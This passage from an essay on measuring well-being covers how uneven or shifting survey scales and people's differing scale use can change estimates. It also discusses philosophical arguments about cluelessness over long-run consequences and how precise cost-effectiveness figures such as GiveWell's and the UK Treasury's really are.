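Kaiser and Lepinteur then looked at how much unevenness it would take to overturn published results. They collected papers on well-being published since 2010 in 30 leading economics journals and could reproduce 73 of them, which contained 28,522 estimated effects. For each estimate, they searched for the least uneven relabelling that would reverse its sign, for example by making unemployment appear to raise well-being. They could reverse about 60% of the signs if they allowed any relabelling, and about 25% if they kept *C* in the plausible range.

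A sign is safe from every relabelling if the effect goes in the same direction at every step. Suppose a job scheme affects answers on a four-point scale. It raises the share of people above the lowest answer by 6 percentage points and the share above the second by 2, but lowers the share giving the top answer by 4. With steps of 1, the average rises by 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.04. If the top step is twice as large as the others, which makes *C* 0.25, the average doesn't change. If it is larger still, the scheme seems to do harm. Had the scheme raised all three shares, we could have changed the size of the steps as much as we liked and the average would still have risen. (Bond and Lang can reverse more results than this because they also let happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur think this matters little in practice, since sliding scales and numbered ones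 gave almost identical estimates.)

The 25% figure makes the literature look more fragile than it is. About 81% of the estimates are for background variables and were not printed in the papers. Plausible relabellings reversed the sign of almost none of the papers' main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Kaiser and Lepinteur also chose the most damaging relabelling separately for each estimate. If people use the scale in one particular way, the relabelling that matches it probably reverses far fewer than a quarter of the signs.

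Statistical significance is less robust. About 85% of the estimates with a *p*-value between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance under a plausible relabelling, but 95% of those with a *p*-value below 0.001 remained significant under any relabelling.

Comparisons of effect sizes are much less robust than the signs of effects. Nine of the papers estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. The table gives their average results in standard deviations of well-being. An increase of one unit in log income means multiplying income by about 2.7.

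| Unevenness allowed | Loss from unemployment | Gain from one unit of log income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| *C* below 0.15 | 0.28 to 0.45 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| *C* below 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.50 | 0.04 to 0.18 |

Kaiser and Lepinteur find that, under plausible relabellings of the well-being scale, unemployment could be 2 to 5 times as bad as a one-unit increase in log income is good. If any relabelling is allowed, the range is 1 to 10 times. The ratio varies because unemployment and income move people across the scale's steps in different proportions, so it depends on which steps represent large differences in well-being.

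Converting the ratio into money magnifies the problem. For somebody on $54,000 a year, a ratio of 2 means that about $345,000 more a year would make up for being unemployed, and a ratio of 5 means about $8 million. Kaiser and Lepinteur got a narrower range from a single American survey by Gallup, the polling company, with 1.2 million responses. With equal steps, the compensation was about $226,000 a year, and with a *C* of up to 0.2 it ran from $186,000 to $312,000. The survey was already so large that more responses would not have narrowed this range.

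These results support Plant about the direction of well-established effects. They count against relying on a survey to work out a price, or exactly how much good one policy does compared with another, particularly when the policies help people at different points on the scale.

### Questions with the same answer for everyone

Even if everybody's steps were equal, Ben's 7 might not mean the same as Ann's. The traditional test uses vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. One describes John, a 63-year-old widower with a weak heart, little spare money and grandchildren who visit often. Everyone rates how satisfied John is with his life. If Danes consistently give him a higher number than Italians, researchers conclude that Danes use higher numbers for the same life, and they adjust the Danes' other answers to account for this.

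The adjustments are usually small. Plant reports that in one European study they moved Denmark from first place to third and changed countries' scores by an average of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. In a worldwide study, average satisfaction was 2.95 for women and 2.93 for men. Adjusting for the vignettes lowered the women's figure to 2.91, which reversed the ranking only because the two averages were so close.

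However, people may disagree about John for other reasons. About 30% of Germans rated him satisfied or very satisfied and 20% rated him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, which looks more like a disagreement about what makes a good life than about how to use numbers. In 2023 the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research organisation, ran a pilot survey with vignettes that also described how the person felt. According to Plant, respondents agreed more about how to rank these vignettes. That is encouraging, but if we tell people that John is "generally happy", we have to assume that they all mean the same thing by those words.

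*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) broadens the method by using "calibration questions", which have the same true answer for everybody. Half were vignettes. The others had nothing to do with well-being and asked how dark a circle was, how curved a line was, or how large a region was on an imaginary continent. If Ben gives every circle a lower number than Ann does, he probably gives his happiness a lower number too. The main sample was 3,358 American workers from an online job site, who answered 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about their own well-being, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

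Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers describe a person's scale use fairly well. The shifter is how far her answers tend to be above or below other people's, and the stretcher is how widely she spreads them. If the average respondent would give a state the number *w*, she gives it

60 + shifter + stretcher × (*w* − 60),

apart from random error. (The 60 is an estimate of where on the scale the two numbers vary independently.) Suppose that Ben has a shifter of −5 and a stretcher of 0.7. When his life improves from what most people would call 50 to what they would call 80, he reports a rise from 48 to 69. The shifter cancels when we subtract one answer from the other, but the stretcher makes a gain of 30 look like a gain of 21.

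Comparing two people's reported points therefore requires adjusting for their stretchers. If Ann's stretcher is 1 and Ben's is 0.7, one of Ben's reported points equals 1/0.7, or about 1.43, of hers. Policy B's 2 points for Ben then equal about 2.86 of Ann's points, slightly less than the 3 points she gains under policy A. If Ben's stretcher were 0.6, policy B would produce the larger gain. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95% of people have stretchers between 0.4 and 1.6, so the same improvement of 10 points could show up as 4 points for one person and 16 for another. Analysts of repeated surveys often compare each person only with her own average, which removes the shifter but not the stretcher.

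### What calibration changes

About three fifths of the differences in scale use that Benjamin and colleagues measured were general, meaning they affected answers on every subject. The rest were specific to one kind of question, so questions about circles cannot correct for them. Removing the general differences and random response error reduced the variance of well-being across people by more than half. Much of the apparent inequality in happiness in such a survey therefore comes from how people answer.

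The adjustment made less difference to comparisons between groups. It barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income and age, but it changed several of the links with anxiety. Benjamin and colleagues explain that scale use varies much less around the average answer for life satisfaction than around the average for anxiety. An adjustment that is safe to skip for one question may therefore matter for another in the same survey.

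Each person's scale use was fairly stable. Over about seven weeks, roughly half of the variation in shifters and nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted. Asking Ben the same question every month would therefore not remove his stretcher. But most differences in scale use would average out in comparisons between large groups, because demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers.

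Differences in people's stretchers (the number of points they report for each point on the average respondent's scale) average out only if they are unrelated to who gains. Suppose that a therapy adds 10 points, on the average respondent's scale, to half the people who take it and does nothing for the others. If the people it helps have an average stretcher of 1, the average gain measured in a trial will be 5. If their average stretcher is 0.7, the measured gain will be 3.5. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the treatment and control groups contain the same mix of people.

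We can't estimate Ben's own exchange rate very accurately from calibration questions. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, against a spread of 0.38 between people's estimates. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and other statistics for groups, and advise against correcting each person's answer. They also have to assume that people use numbers the same way for their own lives as for the calibration questions. The evidence for this is positive but not strong. People who gave higher numbers to the circles, lines and regions also tended to give higher numbers to their own well-being, but the correlation was only 0.12. For the vignettes, the correlation was 0.39, though part of that could be because people imagined the vignettes happening in lives like their own.

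In 2025 The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published two reviews of the paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Klotzbücher, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. The reviewers were Caspar Kaiser, co-author of the slider study, and Alberto Prati, who also works on scale use. Both gave the paper an overall rating of 95 (The Unjournal, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being*, 2025). Kaiser called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples (The Unjournal, *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*). This criticism is fair, because the survey sampled online job workers. A revised paper will add data from the Understanding America Study, and The Unjournal plans to evaluate it again. Until then, these effect sizes are best treated as estimates for one unusual group.

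### Scales that shift over time

Suppose that Ben answers 8, loses the use of his legs, and answers 8 again two years later. He may be as happy as before, or he may be less happy and now use 8 for a life he would once have called a 6. Mark Fabian, who studies well-being and public policy, calls the second possibility scale norming, and argued in 2022 that it undermines the use of life-satisfaction data to judge people's welfare.

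Bond and Lang found some evidence that people change how they use the scale. Using a British survey that questioned the same people every year, they compared people's answers from years when they were disabled with those from years when they were not. In the disabled years, people seemed to need less satisfaction to choose the top answers, so part of their apparent recovery in satisfaction was a change in how they answered. This test assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve, or a simple stretching of one, which Bond and Lang elsewhere give reason to doubt.

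Plant is more sceptical that people's scales shift. People's answers return fully to their old level after a bereavement, but only partly after they become disabled or lose a job. He argues that if people simply reset their scales after a shock, their answers would return fully every time. But people might reset their scales by different amounts after different events, so the pattern doesn't rule out a partial shift after disability.

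Plant also cites two studies of memory. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik used a German survey that had recorded people's life satisfaction for years. They showed respondents nine simple graphs and asked which looked most like the course of their own satisfaction. On average, the past answers of people who picked a given graph roughly followed its shape. Plant takes this as a sign that people had kept using the scale in the same way, since otherwise their memories would have had to be wrong in a way that happened to match their past answers. But some of them may have remembered the numbers they had given, which would match the record even if the meaning of those numbers had changed.

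In the other study, Kaiser examined about 75,000 people who had rated their lives this year and last year and said whether things had got better or worse. About 6,000 contradicted themselves, for example by saying that life had improved while giving a lower number. Even when Kaiser assumed that a shifting scale caused every contradiction, none of the main effects changed sign. This suggests that shifts in the scale within a year are rarely large enough to reverse an effect. The method is poorly suited to detecting slow drift over decades, because a scale that moved by a tenth of a point each year would produce very few contradictions.

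### Which errors remain

Several kinds of error can affect the same answer, and a larger sample helps with only some of them.

| Source of error | Does averaging remove it? | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or hasty answers | Yes | More people, or repeated questions |
| Personal shifters and stretchers | Mostly, unless they differ between groups or go with who gains | Calibration questions |
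| Steps that are uneven in the same way for everybody | No | Evidence about the shape of the scale |
| A scale that shifts because of the event or treatment | No | Calibration questions before and after |
| Different strengths of feeling behind the same answer | Only if unrelated to who gains | No known test |

Researchers could check whether a treatment shifts people's scales by asking the treated and control groups the same calibration questions before and after the treatment. If only the treated group changed its ratings of the same vignettes, the treatment had probably changed how people use the numbers, and researchers could correct the estimated effect. Questions about how dark a circle is would not be enough on their own, since therapy might change what someone means by a satisfying life without changing what she means by a dark circle. The best questions would be vignettes that describe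 feelings, like those in the Happier Lives Institute's pilot.

Uneven steps are harder to test for, because researchers have to compare the scale with something else. Kaiser and Lepinteur mention earlier work in which people's satisfaction with their jobs and homes predicted whether they later left, and the chance of leaving changed by nearly the same amount with each point on the scale. This supports equal steps only if people's readiness to leave depends evenly on how dissatisfied they feel. Bond and Lang warn that another outcome might imply different spacing. If researchers tried many unrelated outcomes and all of them implied the same spacing, that agreement would be hard to explain unless the scale had that spacing. If the outcomes disagreed, estimates of trade-offs, such as how much income would make up for unemployment, would still have wide ranges.

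None of these tests would detect the difference between minds that Jevons imagined, because Ben could feel everything more strongly than Ann and still give the same numbers to the circles and to John.

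## Whether unknown consequences swamp measured differences

Even a perfect well-being survey would cover only the people who answered it, over the years it ran. A town's policies also affect people who haven't been born yet, mostly in ways nobody can foresee. Some philosophers argue that we can therefore measure only a tiny part of the effects that matter, and that one policy's measured advantage over another is thus weak evidence that it is better overall.

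Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, turned this into an objection to consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend on consequences. Utilitarianism is the best-known version. He argued that if nearly all the consequences of an act are unknowable, consequentialism can't guide us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, part of his case is that our acts affect which people will exist.

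Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains how easily a small act can have large unforeseen consequences. In one example, someone stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them arrive everywhere at slightly different times, delaying or hurrying other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. That child will do many things that the other child would not have done, and many of them will matter more than one safe crossing. The number of people affected then grows with each generation.

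### Why distant effects don't fade or cancel

Greaves's example is a good reason to doubt the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's view that we can ignore remote consequences because they shrink towards zero, like ripples on a pond. Good and bad effects will partly cancel, but Greaves points out that the sum of many independent effects tends to get further from zero as their number grows. If each effect is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of the total is the square root of the number of effects, so it is 10 after 100 effects and 100 after 10,000. Random error shrinks when we take an average, but here we care about the total.

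Suppose an act has a known gain of 100 compared with doing nothing, and the unknown part of the difference follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10,000. The act turns out better whenever the unknown part is above −100, which has a probability of only 50.4%. Greaves thinks we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

But the act's expected gain, meaning the average over everything that might happen, is still 100: 100 from the known effect plus 0 from the unknown ones. Suppose we had to choose between two sealed envelopes containing large unknown sums, one with a £100 note clipped to the outside. If nothing suggests which envelope contains more, we should take the one with the note, although it will be the worse choice almost half the time. A £101 note would be a slightly stronger reason, so measuring the known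 gain more precisely is still informative.

The advantage also becomes easier to see when we repeat such acts. The table assumes that their unknown parts are independent.

| Number of acts | Total known gain | Standard deviation of the unknown part | Chance that the acts turn out better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 50.4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 54.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 84.1% |
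| 40,000 | 4 million | 2 million | 97.7% |

Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, also uses statistical theory to argue against Lenman that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences.

This depends on the unknown consequences averaging zero. Greaves defends that assumption by pairing each possibility with its opposite. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but for any story in which it does, there is an exactly parallel one in which not helping her does. We have no more reason to believe one than the other, so we should give them equal probability.

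Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities that our evidence doesn't distinguish. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half when we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one quarter when we divide them into red, blue, green and other colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs restrictions. People use it sensibly when they give an unfamiliar coin an even chance of landing heads, and she argues that interpreting medical trials requires something similar. Nobody has stated the right restrictions in full, but the two stories about the dictator are symmetrical, unlike "red" and "not red".

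That seems to be a good answer to Lenman. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, replies instead that the argument should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. Neither reply covers cases where we have conflicting evidence about the distant effects.

### The dog on the beach

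Lenman also gives an example in which a small known difference seems too trivial to matter. The Allies must choose between two beaches, A and B, for the D-Day landings. One is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but they have no idea which. They do know that landing on beach A will break a dog's leg. If the beaches have equal expected military value, the dog's leg decides the choice in favor of beach B, yet Lenman thinks it is at best an extremely weak reason.

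Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, grants the example some force but thinks it shows only that unknown consequences can swamp small benefits. If landing on beach A would instead kill a hundred civilians, we should obviously choose beach B, even though we would know no more than before about which landing would defeat Hitler. Similarly, we should stop a terrorist from detonating a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, even though stopping him will change who is born and might lead to another Hitler.

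Cowen explains the reaction to the dog with what he calls the Principle of Roughness. Somebody who considers Mozart and Beethoven roughly equal doesn't have to declare Beethoven the better composer when a new two-minute piano piece of his is discovered, though fifty new symphonies as good as the Ninth would probably change her mind. He thinks that, similarly, only large goals stand out clearly against our uncertainty about the long run. He suggests giving less weight to small benefits, such as making American families $20 richer, when that uncertainty is high.

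A wide spread of possible outcomes is not enough to support the kind of floor that Cowen's position implies. The known gain of 100 adds 100 to the expected total whether the standard deviation of the unknown part is 10 or 10,000. Cowen makes a similar point about two experimental remedies for a million children with smallpox. He says we should use the remedy that is slightly more likely to cure more of them, however widely the possible number of cures ranges. His example of the composers doesn't depend on a wide spread either, since we may know all their music and still be unable to weigh Mozart's strengths exactly against Beethoven's.

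Cowen also argues that the future might be short, for example because an asteroid could strike. If everything else is impossible to estimate, he thinks this possibility should decide the matter in favour of the near-term benefit. But that treats the consequences we can't estimate as if their expected value were zero. If it could be well above or well below zero, adding a small definite benefit won't show whether the total is positive or negative.

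### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves thinks the serious problem arises when we have some reasons to expect one act's distant effects to be much better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. She calls this complex cluelessness, to distinguish it from the simple cluelessness in the case of the old lady.

Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect people from malaria. Charity evaluators estimate how many deaths of children under five the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may have children too. A fall in child mortality also changes how many children other families choose to have. If the population ends up larger overall, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, and the effect could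 be larger than the benefit to the children themselves. She also mentions the political scientist Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments come under less pressure to provide them.

The principle of indifference doesn't help here because the arguments that the world has too many people don't mirror the arguments that it has too few, and it would be a strange coincidence if they balanced exactly. Greaves suggests that we represent our beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function gives the act an expected value, so the act has a range of expected values.

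The next table compares this with the earlier case.

| | Evenly unknown effects | Conflicting reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Known gain | 100 | 100 |
| Unknown part | averages 0, with a standard deviation of 10,000 | expected value somewhere between −500 and +400 |
| Expected total | 100 | between −400 and +500 |
| Compared with doing nothing | better | unranked |

Raising the known gain from 100 to 101 makes the act slightly more attractive in the first case but leaves it unranked in the second, as with the ranges of exchange rates between people. The known gain would have to exceed 500 for the act to be better at every value in the range. Repeating the act doesn't help if the same conflict affects every repetition. The expected total for 10,000 such acts runs from −4 million to +5 million, because the uncertainty grows as fast as the gain, much as it does with a shared error.

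If unknown effects grow with the size of the benefit, they can swamp large differences as well as small ones, which is a problem for Cowen's view that large benefits are safe. A gain of 600 would outweigh unknown effects that stayed between −500 and +400. But a programme that prevents six times as many deaths probably affects population about six times as much. Its unknown effects would then range from −3,000 to +2,400, so its total could be anywhere from −2,400 to +3,000.

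The conflicting arguments can also cancel out when two options have similar likely effects on society. Suppose that two kinds of bednet prevent the same deaths at the same cost, but one is more comfortable to sleep under. The arguments about population apply equally to both, so a measured advantage of 1 for the comfortable net is a reason to choose it. The choice will still affect who is born, but we have no reason to expect those effects to favor either net. The more two options differ in their likely effects on society, the less we can rely on this cancellation.

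Greaves is cautious about how much complex cluelessness should trouble people. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to give up caffeine can involve the same kind of conflict, and most people make such choices without much distress. She considers rules that permit both options in an unranked pair and rules that permit neither. She tentatively prefers a rule on which there is no definite answer about whether either option is permissible, because this best explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable. Under any of these rules, the measured gain of 100 would not decide the choice.

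### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Calculating an expected value also requires a list of possible outcomes, and our list may omit the most important ones. Philosophers call this unawareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, following Robert Nozick, gives the example of neolithic people trying to foresee their effects on the twenty-first century. They could hardly have assigned even a low probability to factories or antibiotics, because they had no concept of either.

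In 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni made unawareness the basis of a more sweeping argument, in a sequence of forum posts addressed to altruists who want to benefit everyone impartially. Even the possibilities we have thought of are vague, he argues, since a description such as "future people care about wild animals" covers both very good and very bad futures. Any exact value we gave it, or gave to the possibilities missing from our list, would be arbitrary. The expected value of an act should therefore be an interval. Tremlett (2026), in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, divides the argument into three main claims:

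- Preferring one act to another on impartial grounds requires that it have a higher expected value, in a broad sense of the term.
- We shouldn't represent expected values with exact numbers, or force ourselves to make a best guess when our understanding is too coarse.
- Our understanding of how acts affect the whole future is too coarse, whether we build formal models or reason informally.

DiGiovanni concludes that we have no impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

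DiGiovanni emphasises that the problem is possible systematic error in our judgments about the distant future, not noise. People discover considerations through their own interests and conversations, so they may come across reasons for their favourite projects more often than reasons against them, or the reverse. In *Cluelessness* (2026), his summary of the argument, he argues that not knowing the net direction of the missing effects doesn't make them symmetric. He also argues that becoming aware of a new possibility should change what we expect of those we still haven't noticed.

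A commenter on Tremlett's announcement replied that we can update when we learn something new and still value genuine unknowns at zero until then. This is a fair answer to that part of the argument. Before we draw a ball from an urn, we may think red and black equally likely. The first ball will change our minds about the second, but that doesn't make the original probabilities wrong. DiGiovanni's argument is stronger when he appeals to what we have already learned. If a town's last three housing schemes had hidden harms, and the town also knows that its officials tend to exaggerate them, it has some evidence about the next scheme, and that evidence isn't evenly balanced.

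### Comparing masses by hand

One reader of the sequence replied by comparing two acts to two objects that look identical but differ in mass by a millionth of a kilogram. One object is heavier, but nobody could tell which by holding them. The reader thought the same could be true of the acts, so we should treat their expected effects as practically equal and perhaps look for more evidence. DiGiovanni accepted that the actual masses are comparable. But he said that if we can't compare the objects on our present evidence, they are incomparable in expectation, and that we would also be clueless about the consequences of looking for more evidence.

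The reader is right that, as with exchange rates, ignorance doesn't show that there is nothing to compare. But our ignorance about the two objects is even. They look and feel the same, so their expected masses are equal, and if we stuck a coin to one, we should expect that one to be heavier.

The analogy would be closer to DiGiovanni's case if one object were much larger, the other seemed to be made of something denser, and we could not pick them up. Sticking a coin to the larger one would then barely help us judge which was heavier. A scale would settle the question, but we have no equivalent way to measure consequences over the next thousand years.

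### When we can ignore the unknown

DiGiovanni himself thinks unawareness is harmless for many ordinary goals. Someone eating a sandwich needn't worry that it could kill her in a way she hasn't imagined, because she roughly understands how sandwiches affect people and people have eaten many of them. A town that cares only about its residents' well-being over the next five years can also usually ignore the unknown effects of a familiar service. Those effects may leave some range of expected values, but it is too narrow to affect the choice.

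Another possible response is to assume at first that unknown effects are small. Suppose we expect them to have a typical size of 100, and then use a speculative argument to estimate them at −5,000, with a typical error of 10,000. By the usual formula for combining estimates, the speculative estimate gets a weight of 100²/(100² + 10,000²), or about 0.0001. It lowers our overall estimate by about 0.5, which leaves the known gain of 100 almost unchanged. But if we first expect unknown effects of around 10,000, the speculative estimate gets a weight of one half and lowers the overall estimate by 2,500. Greaves's case of the old lady is a reason to expect large effects, so we would need some evidence for the smaller figure, beyond the fact that it makes decisions easier.

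We could also leave out the effects we can't assess, an approach known as bracketing. Aldred (2026), in *Results*, describes an essay defending it, which was entered in a competition on DiGiovanni's argument. The essay proposes that we ask how an act affects each person and set aside the people for whom we have no idea. Bednets clearly benefit the children they protect, so we might count that benefit and ignore the argument about population. One of the competition's judges replied that the nets may also be clearly good for some people in the far future and clearly bad for others, in which case the problem returns.

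### Intervals that still allow comparisons

Some options are worse than others even if we accept the intervals. Suppose only two probability functions are admissible. Act X is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, act Y is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and act Z is worth 4 on both. Neither X nor Y beats Z on both functions, but tossing a coin to choose between X and Y is worth 5 on both, which beats Z. Another essay that Aldred describes uses this kind of reasoning to rule out options. A judge found the reasoning neat but thought it gave little support to the remaining options, since an act that is best on one function may be terrible on another.

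Magnus Vinding proposed that one act can be better than another to a degree. In the version that Aldred reports, we subtract the midpoint of one act's interval from the midpoint of the other's and divide by half the sum of their widths. The total from −400 to +500 has a midpoint of 50 and a half-width of 450, so the act is better than doing nothing to degree 50/450, or about 0.11. With a known gain of 300, the degree would be about 0.56. Measured differences would therefore count even when they are below 500.

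It seems wrong to treat an interval from −1 to +1,000,000 like one from −1,000,000 to +1, and Vinding's method avoids this. But its results depend on the ends of the interval, which are usually very hard to estimate. If the unknown part could be as low as −650 instead of −500, the midpoint would fall from 50 to −25 and doing nothing would rank higher. One judge raised this worry and also objected that something irrelevant to the choice can change the method's result.

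Suppose that three probability functions are admissible. Act A is worth 10, 0 and 0 on them, and act B is worth 4 on each, so A has the higher midpoint, by 5 to 4. Now add an event that will happen whichever act we choose, worth 0, 20 and −20. The totals for A are 10, 20 and −20, with a midpoint of 0, and those for B are 4, 24 and −16, with a midpoint of 4. B now has the higher midpoint, although the event adds the same to both acts. This makes midpoints a poor general measure, but some other way of assigning degrees might avoid the problem. Aldred reports that the competition did not significantly change the judges' minds.

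### Evidence about the size of the interval

Only the case with conflicting reasons supports a floor. Improving well-being surveys would not lower the floor of 500 in the example, because the range comes from effects that the surveys don't measure. But the −500 and the +400 need as much support as an exact estimate would. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, distinguishes hard questions from those on which nobody could form a reasonable judgment, however carefully they investigated. Examples of hard questions support the claim that such questions are hard much better than the claim that nobody could reasonably judge them.

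Evidence about past programmes could narrow the range for some effects. Suppose researchers followed 400 health programmes for fifty years, along with similar places that had none, and the later effects had a standard deviation of 1,000. The average later effect would have a standard error of 1,000/√400 = 50. If that average was close to zero, a range of about −100 to +100 would be more reasonable for the expected later effect of a similar programme than −500 to +400. For bednets, researchers could begin with the effect of lower child mortality on birth rates, though they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good.

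Researchers could also check old predictions about the side effects of policies to see how often forecasters got the direction right after five, twenty and fifty years. If the forecasters did much better than chance, we could give their reasons more weight and narrow the range. If they did no better than chance and their errors showed no bias in either direction, the conflicting reasons would be close to worthless as evidence, and it would be more reasonable to treat the effects as equally likely to be good or bad. Some population and climate projections have held up well for decades, but predicting the size of a population is much easier than predicting whether one programme will make the world better.

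It would help to know how often people later discovered an important effect that nobody had listed beforehand, and how often that effect reversed the original verdict. DiGiovanni's wide intervals would look more plausible if reversals were common even for familiar programmes with well-measured benefits. A town could be more confident in acting on its measurements if they were rare. Historical records could answer this only in part, because they cover a few decades or centuries and only the effects that people have since noticed.

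## When a more precise estimate would change a decision

A town that can fund only one of two proposals must choose without being able to foresee every consequence. Precision can be illusory here in three ways. A figure may have more digits than the evidence supports, someone may treat a narrow lead as settled, or new data may be unable to change the choice. Even if the town rounds its figures sensibly, it can still read too much into which one is higher, and even a perfect measurement may have no bearing on what it should do.

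### Digits the evidence doesn't support

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), in a guide last updated in November 2025, estimates that saving a life costs about $5,500 with malaria nets, $4,000 with malaria medication and $3,500 with vitamin A supplements. Its models produce estimates to the dollar, but it rounds them up to the nearest $500 because it doubts that the models can detect differences of a few hundred dollars.

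Even the rounded figures look more exact than they are. In an example from GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), the best guess was that a net campaign in Uganda did 18 times as much good as giving people the money in cash. The 25th percentile was 7 times and the 75th was 27, so GiveWell thought the true figure was as likely to be outside that range as inside it.

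*Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (Manski, 2019) uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. In 2017 the office predicted that a bill to repeal part of Obamacare would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged uncertainty but gave no range. A legislator who would accept the bill only if it saved at least $200 billion needs to know whether the likely range is $300 to $370 billion or $100 to $600 billion. Manski suggests publishing the 10th and 90th percentiles.

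Manski finds little evidence for the general claim that the public can't cope with ranges. Economists have often told him this, but people differ a lot in how they deal with uncertainty. He accepts that a single number simplifies a decision, but it may also make the decision worse if the number isn't credible.

The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being values one extra point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The Treasury calls this unit a well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. A scheme that costs £8,000 per WELLBY is worth the money anywhere in that range, but one that costs £12,000 is not worth it at the low value. The range reflects uncertainty about the monetary value of a point, but not about whether a point means the same thing for different people. The Happier Lives Institute also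 doesn't correct for changes in how people use the scale when it ranks charities by well-being per dollar. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* criticises this practice.

### Narrow leads

Suppose a town estimates that programme P does 1.2 times as much good per pound as programme Q. Errors in such estimates tend to be proportional, so natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, are easier to work with. Suppose also that the estimate for each programme has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, so each has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the truth.

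The typical error in the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The measured lead is ln 1.2, or about 0.18, a quarter of that error. If the errors follow a bell curve and we had no expectations beforehand (a flat prior), the chance that the leader is truly better is Φ(ln *r* / 0.71), where *r* is the measured ratio.

| Measured ratio | Chance that the leader is truly better |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60% |
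| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

The same rough method is barely better than a coin toss when the ratio is 1.2, but it is good enough when the ratio is 10. To be 95% sure about a lead of 1.2, the town would have to cut each error to about 0.08, which would take around 41 times as much data even if all the error were random.

The ranking would be more reliable if the two estimates shared errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the chance that the ranking is correct for a ratio of 1.2 would rise to 79%. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, found in 2025 that its estimates for GiveWell's grants were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's. If that factor were the same for every grant, it would not change the order of GiveWell's grants. It could still reverse a close comparison between one of them and a grant that only Coefficient Giving had assessed.

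GiveWell wrote in September 2026 that its estimates are "extremely rough" and mainly useful for finding large differences. It funds programmes that it thinks do at least 6 times as much good as its benchmark, which is the value of the extra spending that cash transfers allow very poor people. It isn't primarily trying to rank the programmes above that threshold, and when their estimates are close it relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record. This fits the table well, although any threshold creates some close comparisons, such as between programmes at 5.9 and 6.1 times the benchmark.

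### Pulling rough estimates towards what we expected

A flat prior is rarely realistic. If most programmes do about equally well, one with an estimate far above the rest has probably been lucky. Shrinkage means moving an estimate towards what we expected beforehand, and moving it further when it is less reliable. If our expectations and the error both follow bell curves, then

best guess = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean), with *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²),

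where *s* is the standard deviation of the prior and *e* is that of the error. The table uses a prior mean of 1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 5.

| Typical error | Weight on the estimate | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. A rival programme with an estimate of 3 and an error of 0.5 has a best guess of 2.6, which is higher than the 1.8 for the programme with an estimate of 5 and an error of 2.

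In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky used this reasoning against donors who took rough calculations at face value. His example was a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. By that formula, a beer with three perfect scores of 5 gets 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

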